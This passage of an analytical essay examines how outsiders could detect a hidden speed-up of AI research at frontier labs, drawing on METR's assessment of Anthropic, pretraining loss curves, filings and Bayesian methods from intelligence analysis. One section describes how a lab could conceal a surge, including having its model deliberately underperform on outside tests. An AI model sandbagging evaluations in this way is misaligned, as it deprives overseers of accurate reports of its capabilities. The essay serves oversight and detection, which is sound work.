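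One commenter worried that readers would "mistake the formality of the presentation" for evidence, when the estimates behind it were crude. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the more basic objection that such models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. The models therefore imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

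In Tadepalli's model, a surge can sustain itself without new chips or staff only if AI improves fast enough both at taking over more research tasks and at getting more research out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it already does. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which is the number of times that kind of progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns have to be above 1.

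The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it could stop a surge even when both returns exceed 1.

A surge that barely met the conditions would also be very slow. In the long run, the pace of progress in this model is proportional to cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work, raised to the power *r* − 1, where *r* is the lower of the two returns. Suppose that this held from the start, and that cumulative research was at first growing fast enough to double in a year. The time needed to reach six times the old pace would be:

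(1 − 1/6) ÷ (ln 2 × (*r* − 1)) years

That is about 17 years at the central estimate of 1.07 and less than ten months at 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's 95% range for efficiency. So even if outsiders had a reliable probability that a surge can sustain itself, they could infer little from it about how quickly they need to notice the surge.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasters behind AI 2027, covers a similarly wide range. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while others stall until the lab gets more computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 30% chance that a lab would go from an AI that could replace its entire coding staff to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three. The model's own figures were 26% and 43%, but he raised both, partly because AI might also speed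 up hardware design and production.

The group has since made very fast surges less likely in its model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that earlier versions omitted the time a lab needs to retrain its models with new algorithms. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also made surges last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for bottlenecks the model might leave out.

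### A surge that begins on 5 January

Suppose that a lab's progress jumps to six times its old pace on 5 January and stays there for a year. That is between Davidson and Houlden's two thresholds, so it is fast, but some forecasters take even faster surges seriously. The lab's shares trade in the United States, and its first quarter closes on 31 March. If it files its report 40 days later, the report appears on 10 May, 125 days after the surge began:

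125 × 6 = 750 days, or about two years of progress at the old pace

The dates of the other signals depend on some assumptions. The lab releases a model every two months, three months after finishing it. Before the surge, its models improved by 15 points a year on a capability index, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, as in the earlier example of a doubling. Five hundred people know about the surge, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking it.

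| Date | Days since the start | What outsiders might notice | Progress so far, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| February of the previous year | 11 months before | Builders clear land, if the surge needs new hardware | None |
| 5 February | 31 | Customers face tighter limits or slower service | 6 months |
| 5 April | 90 | An executive says progress has sped up | 1.5 years |
| 10 May | 125 | The lab files its quarterly report | 2.1 years |
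| 5 June | 151 | The first model built during the surge comes out and is a much bigger step than usual | 2.5 years |
| 5 August | 212 | The next model makes the faster trend clear | 3.5 years |
| 15 September | 253 | The chance of at least one leak reaches 50% | 4.2 years |
| 5 November | 304 | Reporters describe tighter security | 5 years |
| 5 January | 365 | A gap in the lab's publications stands out | 6 years |

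The date for customers is a judgement. The date for the executive assumes a delay about as short as Amodei's in September 2026, when he described a speed-up since the summer. The security date is based on the ten months between o1's first release and the reports about how OpenAI had protected it. The last date allows six months for papers already in the queue to come out, and six more for the lack of new ones to look unusual.

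The leak date depends heavily on how many people know. If only 50 people knew, the chance of a leak would take almost seven years to reach 50%.

An outsider might also notice nothing in the 10 May report, especially if the lab combines research and serving costs in one line, as Anthropic does.

A surge that began in the last quarter of the year could take longer to appear in the accounts, because companies don't file a separate report for that quarter. If Anthropic's surge had begun on 5 October 2026, the accounts for that quarter would not be due until the end of March, 177 days later, although companies often announce their main results before they file.

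RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) describes a May proposal that could lengthen the wait further by letting companies report twice a year instead of every quarter, with 40 or 45 days to file. The SEC asked for comments by 6 July before deciding whether to adopt it, according to Mondaq's *Form 10-Q May Become Optional* (2026). Under that rule, the lab in this example could wait until about 9 August to file its first accounts of the year. By then it would have made as much progress as it would have made in about three and a half years at its old pace.

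Scores from released models are much more useful for detecting a fast surge than a slow one. The new trend starts with the model released on 5 April, which the lab finished as the surge began. With the scores of that model and the June model, an observer would have an 83% chance of detecting a sixfold jump in pace, and the August model's score would make detection almost certain. If the pace had only doubled, the scores would not give clear evidence until early December, by which time the lab would have made progress that would have taken 22 months at the old pace. The sixfold surge becomes clear four months earlier, but outsiders are further behind at that point because the lab has already made 42 months of progress at the old pace.

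If the lab holds its models back for longer, the June and August dates move later or never arrive.

### Signals that can come before or after

A lab may tighten security before a surge because it forecasts one, or afterward in response to a result. News of the change can also come out long after the lab acted, as it did with o1, so an observer should note both the date of the change and the date it was reported.

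Executives' statements can describe an advance that has happened, as Amodei's September essay did, or one they expect, as Anthropic's S-1 did. If a remark such as "AI is transforming our research" doesn't include a date or name a model, an observer can't tell whether it came before or after the advance.

Chip purchases come before a surge driven by hardware but may come after one driven by software. How soon the lab wants the chips is a useful clue. A contract for 2029 more likely reflects a long-term plan, while paying extra for chips this month suggests that the lab needs them for something already under way, though the need may just come from customer demand.

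Chan and colleagues expect human researchers to become more valuable before AI fully replaces them, because AI makes each of them more productive. A lab might therefore hire more researchers early in a surge and fewer later. An observer who expected staff numbers to fall from the start would take the early hiring as evidence against a surge.

The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is also hard to classify. It could be a leading indicator, because falling costs help determine whether a surge can sustain itself. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about this, more than all the model's other inputs combined. But Chan and colleagues expect automated research to produce large, sustained efficiency gains, which would make these gains a lagging indicator. For now, outsiders would struggle to use efficiency gains as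 either kind of indicator, because published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

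## Would outsiders have noticed the speed-up measured inside Anthropic in 2026?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best available test of the external signals because it quantifies a speed-up that outsiders had been trying to judge from public evidence. The test is to compare its figure with what a careful reader could have concluded before its publication.

### What did METR find?

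METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

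Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

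METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, so people were still running the research during the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it did not want to help other developers move faster. Even the redacted evidence was inconclusive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

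### Did the figures on code imply a doubling?

The most striking public numbers came from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June. It reported the share of code that Claude wrote, and also that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI.

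Anthropic said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without accounting for their quality. Some of the extra code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they may not speed up development of the next model.

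Even when AI writes good code, it speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week coding and AI makes that part eight times as fast. Coding then takes 5% of the old week and everything else still takes 60%, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast overall.

Faster researchers don't produce equally faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

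1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better software takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI adds only labour, the lab needs 3², or nine, times as much labour.
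3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the lab needs still more labour to keep up the new pace.

Cotra estimated the result of the first two steps at four to nine times and the final figure at perhaps ten times, which is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff were informally reporting by then.

The first two steps also work in the other direction, from a public figure to the speed-up it would imply:

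speed-up factor = ½ + ½ × √(labour multiple)

| Public figure | Labour multiple | Implied speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of research | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| Eight times as much code, after adjustment | At least 2 | At least 1.2 |
| Median staff estimate in March | 4 | 1.5 |
| Eight times as much code, at face value | 8 | 1.9 |

The last row comes closest to METR's result, but only by assuming that research consists entirely of code. The adjusted row uses an argument METR's Thomas Kwa made in July. According to the summary on METR's research *Notes* page, the argument shows that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code plausibly means that coding agents alone more than double what individual researchers can do.

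By Anthropic's September measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If people spent no time on that share and did the other 74% at their old pace, they would finish everything 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. This estimate is probably too low, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

Outsiders also had good reason to distrust the staff estimate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found it weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty judging their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the claim to mean that AI helped as much as if every employee worked four hours for each actual hour, including time in meetings, and considers this very unlikely.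 If Cotra is right, the true gain by October was more than twice that.

### Contracts and public trends

Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $895 billion by early November. An observer would have correctly inferred a speed-up from them, but for the wrong reason, since faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The commitments are also a poor guide to the size of individual models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A 90-day run on the whole first cluster at Colossus 2 would use about 15 times that many.

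Some public trends did show progress nearly doubling in speed, but over a different period. Anthropic reported in a June article that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months instead of every seven, or 1.75 times as fast. Signs of that change date from 2024, which puts much of the faster trend within the period METR used to represent Anthropic's normal pace.

Revenue was also misleading because the combined total could accelerate without any company growing faster. In the spring, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

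The most useful public trend was Anthropic's own index, whose scores bent upwards with Mythos Preview in April. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an observer who used only released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. METR's report added scores for internal models, which rule out a single jump as the whole explanation.

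Mowshowitz says that those extra scores raised the estimate only from about 1.7, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9. A LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits quite well. Two of the internal models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

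### What Anthropic said about its own pace

Anthropic came close to announcing the doubling several times, first in its August risk report, where it said AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

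Anthropic's public statement may still have been correct, because it compared research with and without AI, whereas METR compared the present with the past. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have led an outsider to conclude, mistakenly, that the statement ruled out a doubling since the previous year.

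The hints became stronger in the autumn. Amodei's essay of 12 September gave no number, but about two weeks later the documentation for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

The clearest hint came on 2 November, when Anthropic warned in its amended S-1 that it might soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra explains that to meet the definition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anyone who looked up the definition would have learned, three days before METR's report, that Anthropic thought a doubling might be close.

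Cotra believes Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What do the loss curves add?

Later in November, OpenAI published a measure of progress that labs had rarely shared. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *n* tokens that came next:

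loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Lower loss is better, and a model that gave each correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls loss log-perplexity and argues that labs should adopt it as a common measure for safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models.

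Almost all of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a lab rewards a model for good answers, so changes in loss don't show that OpenAI's models were improving seven times as fast. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. For almost three years, most of OpenAI's progress came from reinforcement learning, so pre-training had been improving very slowly before it sped up.

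Suppose a lab's models gain 15 points a year, 1 from pre-training and 14 from reinforcement learning. If pre-training then contributes seven times as much, the total rises to 21 points a year, only 1.4 times the old pace.

The bend in the curve could also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test text was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can alter the loss even if the model is no better. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the bend and thinks the data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating.

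Anthropic responded on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the company's own loss curve and scores on its capability index, including results for three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Outsiders lacked dated results for successive internal models when they tried to interpret leaks about "far more powerful" systems that month.

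Outsiders usually can't measure loss, though, because they need the probabilities from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and labs don't normally give customers access to those. OpenAI published its curve about nine months after the bend, and only because it decided that the benefit outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors its progress.

### Which measurements would settle the question?

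Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They recommend using several together because none is reliable alone. The table covers the metrics most relevant to a speed-up.

| Metric | What it could show | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Scores of public models |
| Randomized trials comparing human and AI work | How much AI really adds | Nothing, unless the lab publishes a trial |
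| Staff surveys | How much faster staff think they are | Results the lab chooses to publish |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they do the research or check AI's work | Very little |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | A rough estimate |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to AI agents and experiments | A rough estimate of research's total share |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | A rough estimate for some labs |

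The two indicators that outsiders can estimate best, the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power, would not have revealed Anthropic's speed-up. The company was still hiring quickly, and a lab can get more from each experiment without reallocating any chips. Even METR did not get a full view of how Anthropic distributed its computing power. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided that power between safety and capabilities work.

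Tests of public models are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Randomized trials would be a better guide to how much AI helps, since they don't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. To establish the pace of progress itself, outsiders would also need dated scores for internal models on tests that are still hard, and estimates of how quickly algorithms were improving. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures from each lab in confidence and publish only industry-wide totals.

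### What if Anthropic had said nothing?

Nearly all the useful evidence came from Anthropic. Without its index, survey, risk report and public statements, an observer in early November would have had little more than contracts, revenue and the scores of released models. Fable 5.2, which scored well above Epoch AI's trend, came out four days after METR's report. Mythos Preview was clearly strong, but one strong model would not have established that progress had sped up.

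Anthropic is an easy case for outside observers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in as it prepared to sell shares, and that Amodei publicly called for a slowdown during the assessment. A lab that wanted to hide a surge would do neither. On the other hand, a doubling is small compared with the surges some forecasters consider possible, and a larger surge would be easier to see in released products.

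METR also had potential conflicts of interest. It acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

People who followed the field closely still disagreed about what was happening. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, but he says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's result suggests that forecast was too low. But METR also said it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3, which would fit Greenblatt's forecast and mean that anyone who announced a doubling in September was wrong.

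## How should an observer combine weak signals into a judgement?

People trying to judge Anthropic's pace from outside have much the same problem as US intelligence analysts had during the Cold War, when they had to work out from speeches and troop movements whether a country was about to attack. From the late 1960s, the CIA experimented with Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for updating a belief when new evidence arrives.

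Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a method in which analysts judged one item of evidence at a time and a computer combined their judgements. The work was split this way because some psychologists had found that people are better at weighing a single item than a whole body of evidence. For each item, the analyst estimated a likelihood ratio. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border before a war as at other times, the ratio is 2, and news of such a move doubles the odds of war.

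### Three signals at one lab

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a lab is in a hidden surge. A newspaper then reports that the lab has moved chips from serving customers to research, a second newspaper reports the same thing, and the lab's next product is a much bigger improvement than usual. The observer assigns these signals likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 4, respectively.

| Evidence so far | Probability if the newspapers had separate sources | Probability if the second repeated the first |
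|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| First newspaper | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Second newspaper | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Bigger product step | 20% | 11% |

If the two newspapers had separate sources, the starting odds of 1 to 99 become 24 to 99, a probability of about 20%. If the second newspaper repeated the first, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the final odds are 12 to 99, a probability of about 11%.

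All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the ratios, which would require records from many labs, some in a surge and some not. Halving all three ratios would change the answer to 3%, and doubling them would change it to 66%. The starting probability matters just as much. An observer who began at 5%, perhaps because of METR's findings at Anthropic, would end at 56%. With this much variation, giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure.

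Most real evidence is weaker than this. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives the example of an Israeli finance minister who described the economy as one "of war and scarcity". An analyst judges that the minister would almost certainly say this (99%) if Israel was planning a major attack, but would probably say it (80%) even if it wasn't. The statement therefore raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%.

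Chip purchases need different treatment from leaks because a purchase can help cause a surge, whereas a leak can only result from one. Zlotnick faced the same problem with President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba, which were meant to change Soviet policy and were not a symptom of it. He advised imagining even odds before the event and asking what they should be afterwards. If learning of a purchase would move an observer's probability of a surge from 50% to 60%, the purchase has an effective likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5.

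### When several signals have one cause

A funding round can lead to new purchases, more hiring and bolder statements within a few months. Suppose a lab raises money in one quarter out of five. Without a surge, each of these three signals has an 80% chance of appearing in a quarter with a funding round and a 10% chance in any other quarter, for an average of 24%. In a surge, each has a 72% chance of appearing whether or not the lab raises money.

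Each signal has a ratio of 72/24, or 3, so multiplying them gives 27 and raises a 1% belief to 21%. But funding rounds often produce all three signals together. Without a surge, the chance of seeing all three in the same quarter is:

0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 10.3%

In a surge, the probability of all three signals appearing is 0.72³, or about 37%. The correct likelihood ratio for the three together is therefore only 3.6, little more than for one signal, and the belief should rise to 3.5%.

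An observer who sees several signals at once should first look for a common cause. If there had been no funding round, the three signals would appear together without a surge only once in 1,000 quarters, so the combination would be strong evidence of one unless something else linked them. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is a common cause of this kind, so a burst of purchases and hiring in early 2027 would be weak evidence about its research.

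For more complicated cases, researchers draw maps of what influences what, called causal Bayesian networks, and use a computer to do the arithmetic. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes a system, funded by the US intelligence agencies' research body, that helps groups of analysts build such maps.

The table rates some pairs of signals by how independent they are likely to be. The ratings are judgements.

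| Pair of signals | Possible common cause | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and hiring | A funding round | Low |
| Two leaks about the same model | One original source | Low |
| Tighter security and fewer publications | A theft or a new secrecy policy | Low |
| Executives' statements at two labs | The same public debate | Low |
| A supplier's filing and a staff leak | A new contract that both describe | Moderate |
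| Audited accounts and a proof that outsiders can check | A generally successful lab | Fairly high |
| Satellite estimates of computing power and outside tests of released models | Ordinary growth in training | Fairly high |

The last two pairs are the closest to independent because different people produce the evidence by different methods. Rumours are much harder to separate, even when they come from different companies. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says its author often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, so an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee could both be repeating the same remark.

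A second source can also confirm a fact without adding a new signal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as an independent check on existing records of data centres. If an image confirms that an announced building exists, the observer no longer needs to doubt the announcement, but the image and the announcement still count as one signal.

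### How many false alarms?

Suppose an observer reviews five labs every month and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any one of them is in a surge:

5 labs × 12 months × 5% = 3 false alarms a year

If surges are rare, most alarms will be false even when the observer is good at spotting real surges. Suppose 1% of monthly reviews cover a lab that is in a surge, and the observer raises an alarm in 80% of those reviews and in 5% of the others. An alarm is then 16 times as likely during a surge as at other times. It raises the probability of a surge from 1% to only 14%, so about six out of seven alarms are false.

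Watching more signals produces more false alarms if any one signal can set off an alarm alone. With ten independent signals, each with a 5% monthly false-alarm rate, a lab that isn't in a surge has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one in any month. Five such labs would produce about 24 false alarms a year, counting at most one per lab per month. The observer should combine the signals first and then decide whether the total justifies an alarm.

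Demanding stronger evidence reduces false alarms but delays real ones. To have only one false alarm every five years, the observer would need to cut the monthly false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.33%. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, the chance of recognizing a real surge in a given month then falls from 80% to about 41%, and the average wait for an alarm rises from 1.25 months to 2.4. During the added delay, a lab working at six times its old pace would make progress that would once have taken about seven months.

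Nobody appears to have measured a false-alarm rate for AI labs, and few people want a record of raising false alarms. A 2013 CIA guide says analysts are reluctant to warn because they fear crying wolf, being wrong, upsetting a group consensus or annoying their superiors. Stating a probability helps because someone who gives a 14% chance of a surge isn't claiming that one has begun. Others can later check whether events given a 14% chance happened about one time in seven, although surges are so rare that this could take decades.

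### What if the lab is trying to hide?

A lab that wanted to hide a surge would try to look normal. *OPSEC Indicators*, US military guidance on the clues that operations leave, notes that analysts are interested in any departure from a normal pattern. The lab could keep launching products on its usual schedule, each a little better than the last, while using a much stronger model internally. It could also rent computing power through another company and let false rumours circulate.

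False rumours make real leaks weaker evidence. Suppose a genuine leak has an 8% chance of appearing in a given month if there is a surge, and a similar but mistaken story has a 2% chance if there isn't. Such a story is then four times as likely with a surge as without one. If false rumours that look the same also appear in 10% of months whether or not there is a surge, the chances of seeing at least one such story become about 17% and 12%, and the ratio falls to less than 1.5.

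*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests ways a lab could suppress signals from staff. A lab that replaced researchers with AI could move them to other teams to avoid a suspicious wave of departures. If it dismissed people, it could say it wanted a smaller, more talented workforce. It could also use AI to profile employees and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work. Outside tests might not help, because the lab could decline to run them or have its model deliberately underperform.

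The cost of faking a signal is often very different from the cost of suppressing it. These ratings are judgements too.

| Signal | Cost to fake | Cost to suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours | Almost nothing | High once many people know |
| Job advertisements | Low | Low |
| A scientific result that outsiders can check | Very high | Almost nothing, since the lab can keep quiet |
| An unusually large product step | High, because it needs a better model | Lost sales from holding the model back |
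| Large data centres | Billions of dollars | Very high for the building, low for the tenant's name |
| Audited accounts | High, and illegal | High, though broad categories can hide research |

A difficult proof is convincing because it is hard to fake, although a lab could still exaggerate how much of the work its model did. The absence of a signal is more informative when the signal is hard to hide. Large buildings and audited accounts are the hardest to hide, but they are mostly evidence about money and hardware, not capability.

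Observers can also be too suspicious. If they treat every open statement as a trick and every silence as concealment, they are no longer learning from evidence. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence* that plentiful evidence of an attack can make analysts sceptical, because they wonder why an enemy planning a surprise would be so obvious.

### Is silence evidence that nothing is happening?

A missing signal is evidence against a surge only if a surge would probably have produced it. The ratio for a missing signal is:

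(1 − chance of the signal in a surge) ÷ (1 − chance of the signal without one)

Some signals tell an observer more when they are missing than when they appear, though silence from staff means little when few people know the secret. Suppose a surge needs new hardware, and a lab undergoing a surge has a 95% chance of adding computing power in a given half-year, compared with 80% for any other lab. Seeing the lab add computing power then multiplies the odds of a surge by only about 1.2 (0.95/0.80). Seeing it add none multiplies them by 0.25 (0.05/0.20), which lowers a 10% belief to 2.7%. The absence of new chips is much weaker evidence against a surge driven by software, because the lab might not need them.

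The observer also has to allow for data centres that searches miss. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. Failing to find a new site therefore doesn't show that none exists.

Schweitzer's team accounted for silence by adding an item to the list of evidence that asked analysts how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that *only* the listed events would occur and be seen. Journalists report events far more often than non-events, so without this item analysts would easily forget to count what was missing. But Grabo says that a quiet period shortly before a crisis is not unusual.

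### Lists, rivals and records

In the late 1940s, crises such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin prompted intelligence agencies to begin listing the actions a country might take before a war. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) defines indicators as observable events that analysts choose in advance and review periodically. Writing the list beforehand makes an observer less likely to decide only in hindsight that something was a warning sign. The observer should not wait for every item on the list to appear, because even a major mobilization involves only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and outsiders see fewer still.

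The question also has to be specific enough to score if the data ever come out, such as "Is this lab's best internal model improving at least twice as fast as a year ago, without the lab having said so?" A question like "Is something big happening at this lab?" is too vague to score.

The observer should then list the rival explanations separately, because "no surge" covers very different situations. Suppose tighter usage limits have a 60% chance in a surge, a 60% chance in a sales boom and a 10% chance in quiet times. If a boom and quiet times are equally likely without a surge, the limits have a 35% chance without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60/35, or about 1.7. Once the lab's revenue figures confirm a boom, the ratio falls to 1. Zlotnick describes the same effect before an invasion. By the time troops move, earlier threats have already ruled out a peaceful explanation, and troop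 movements are almost as likely if the country is only applying pressure as if it is going to war.

Finally, the observer should record in advance what would change the estimate. An observer who puts the chance of a hidden surge at 5% might write that two successive products well above the trend would raise it to at least 20%, and that it would fall to 1% if an outside evaluator saw internal scores and found that progress had continued at the old pace. The exact numbers matter less than writing them down beforehand.

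Evidence becomes less informative with age, so an observer should set a point at which to drop it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 is good evidence about that autumn but much weaker evidence about the following summer. Schweitzer's team dropped evidence from before a fixed recent period and recalculated from the original starting estimates using what remained. They also never entered a probability of zero, because no later evidence can raise it.

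### Do these methods improve judgement?

The best-known live test of using Bayes' theorem to combine weak signals is encouraging but proves little. In August 1969, some US intelligence officers thought the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six CIA analysts started with probabilities of an attack between 20% and 85%, then updated them each week both by intuition and with Bayes' theorem. No attack came, and five of the six analysts' Bayesian estimates had been lower than their intuitive ones throughout, and so closer to the truth. But this was one event, and any method that produced lower probabilities would have been more accurate.

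Schweitzer reports a similar result from three later series of CIA forecasts, in which the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than analysts' intuition did. None of the hostilities in question occurred, so the forecasts could not show whether the method would have warned of a real war, which is what someone watching for a surge would most want to know.

Fisk found a clearer benefit in record-keeping. Before the experiment, analysts accused one another of ignoring important facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards they could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing as irrelevant while another had taken it as a strong sign of peace. The team also merged duplicate events before rating them, which guards against counting a repeated newspaper story twice.

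Training can make people's probability estimates more consistent. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) found that 43 analysts' answers followed Bayes' theorem more closely after brief instruction. Consistent estimates can still be wrong if the likelihood ratios are wrong, and for AI labs those ratios are guesses.

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a popular alternative, has worse results. Analysts using ACH compare each item of evidence with every hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, those who used ACH assigned probabilities no more accurately than those who used whatever method they liked. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH departs from Bayes' theorem when the hypotheses start with very unequal probabilities. A hidden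 surge with a starting probability of 1% is such a case. An ACH user could rank it first because all three signals in the earlier example fit it best, even though its probability was still no more than 20%.

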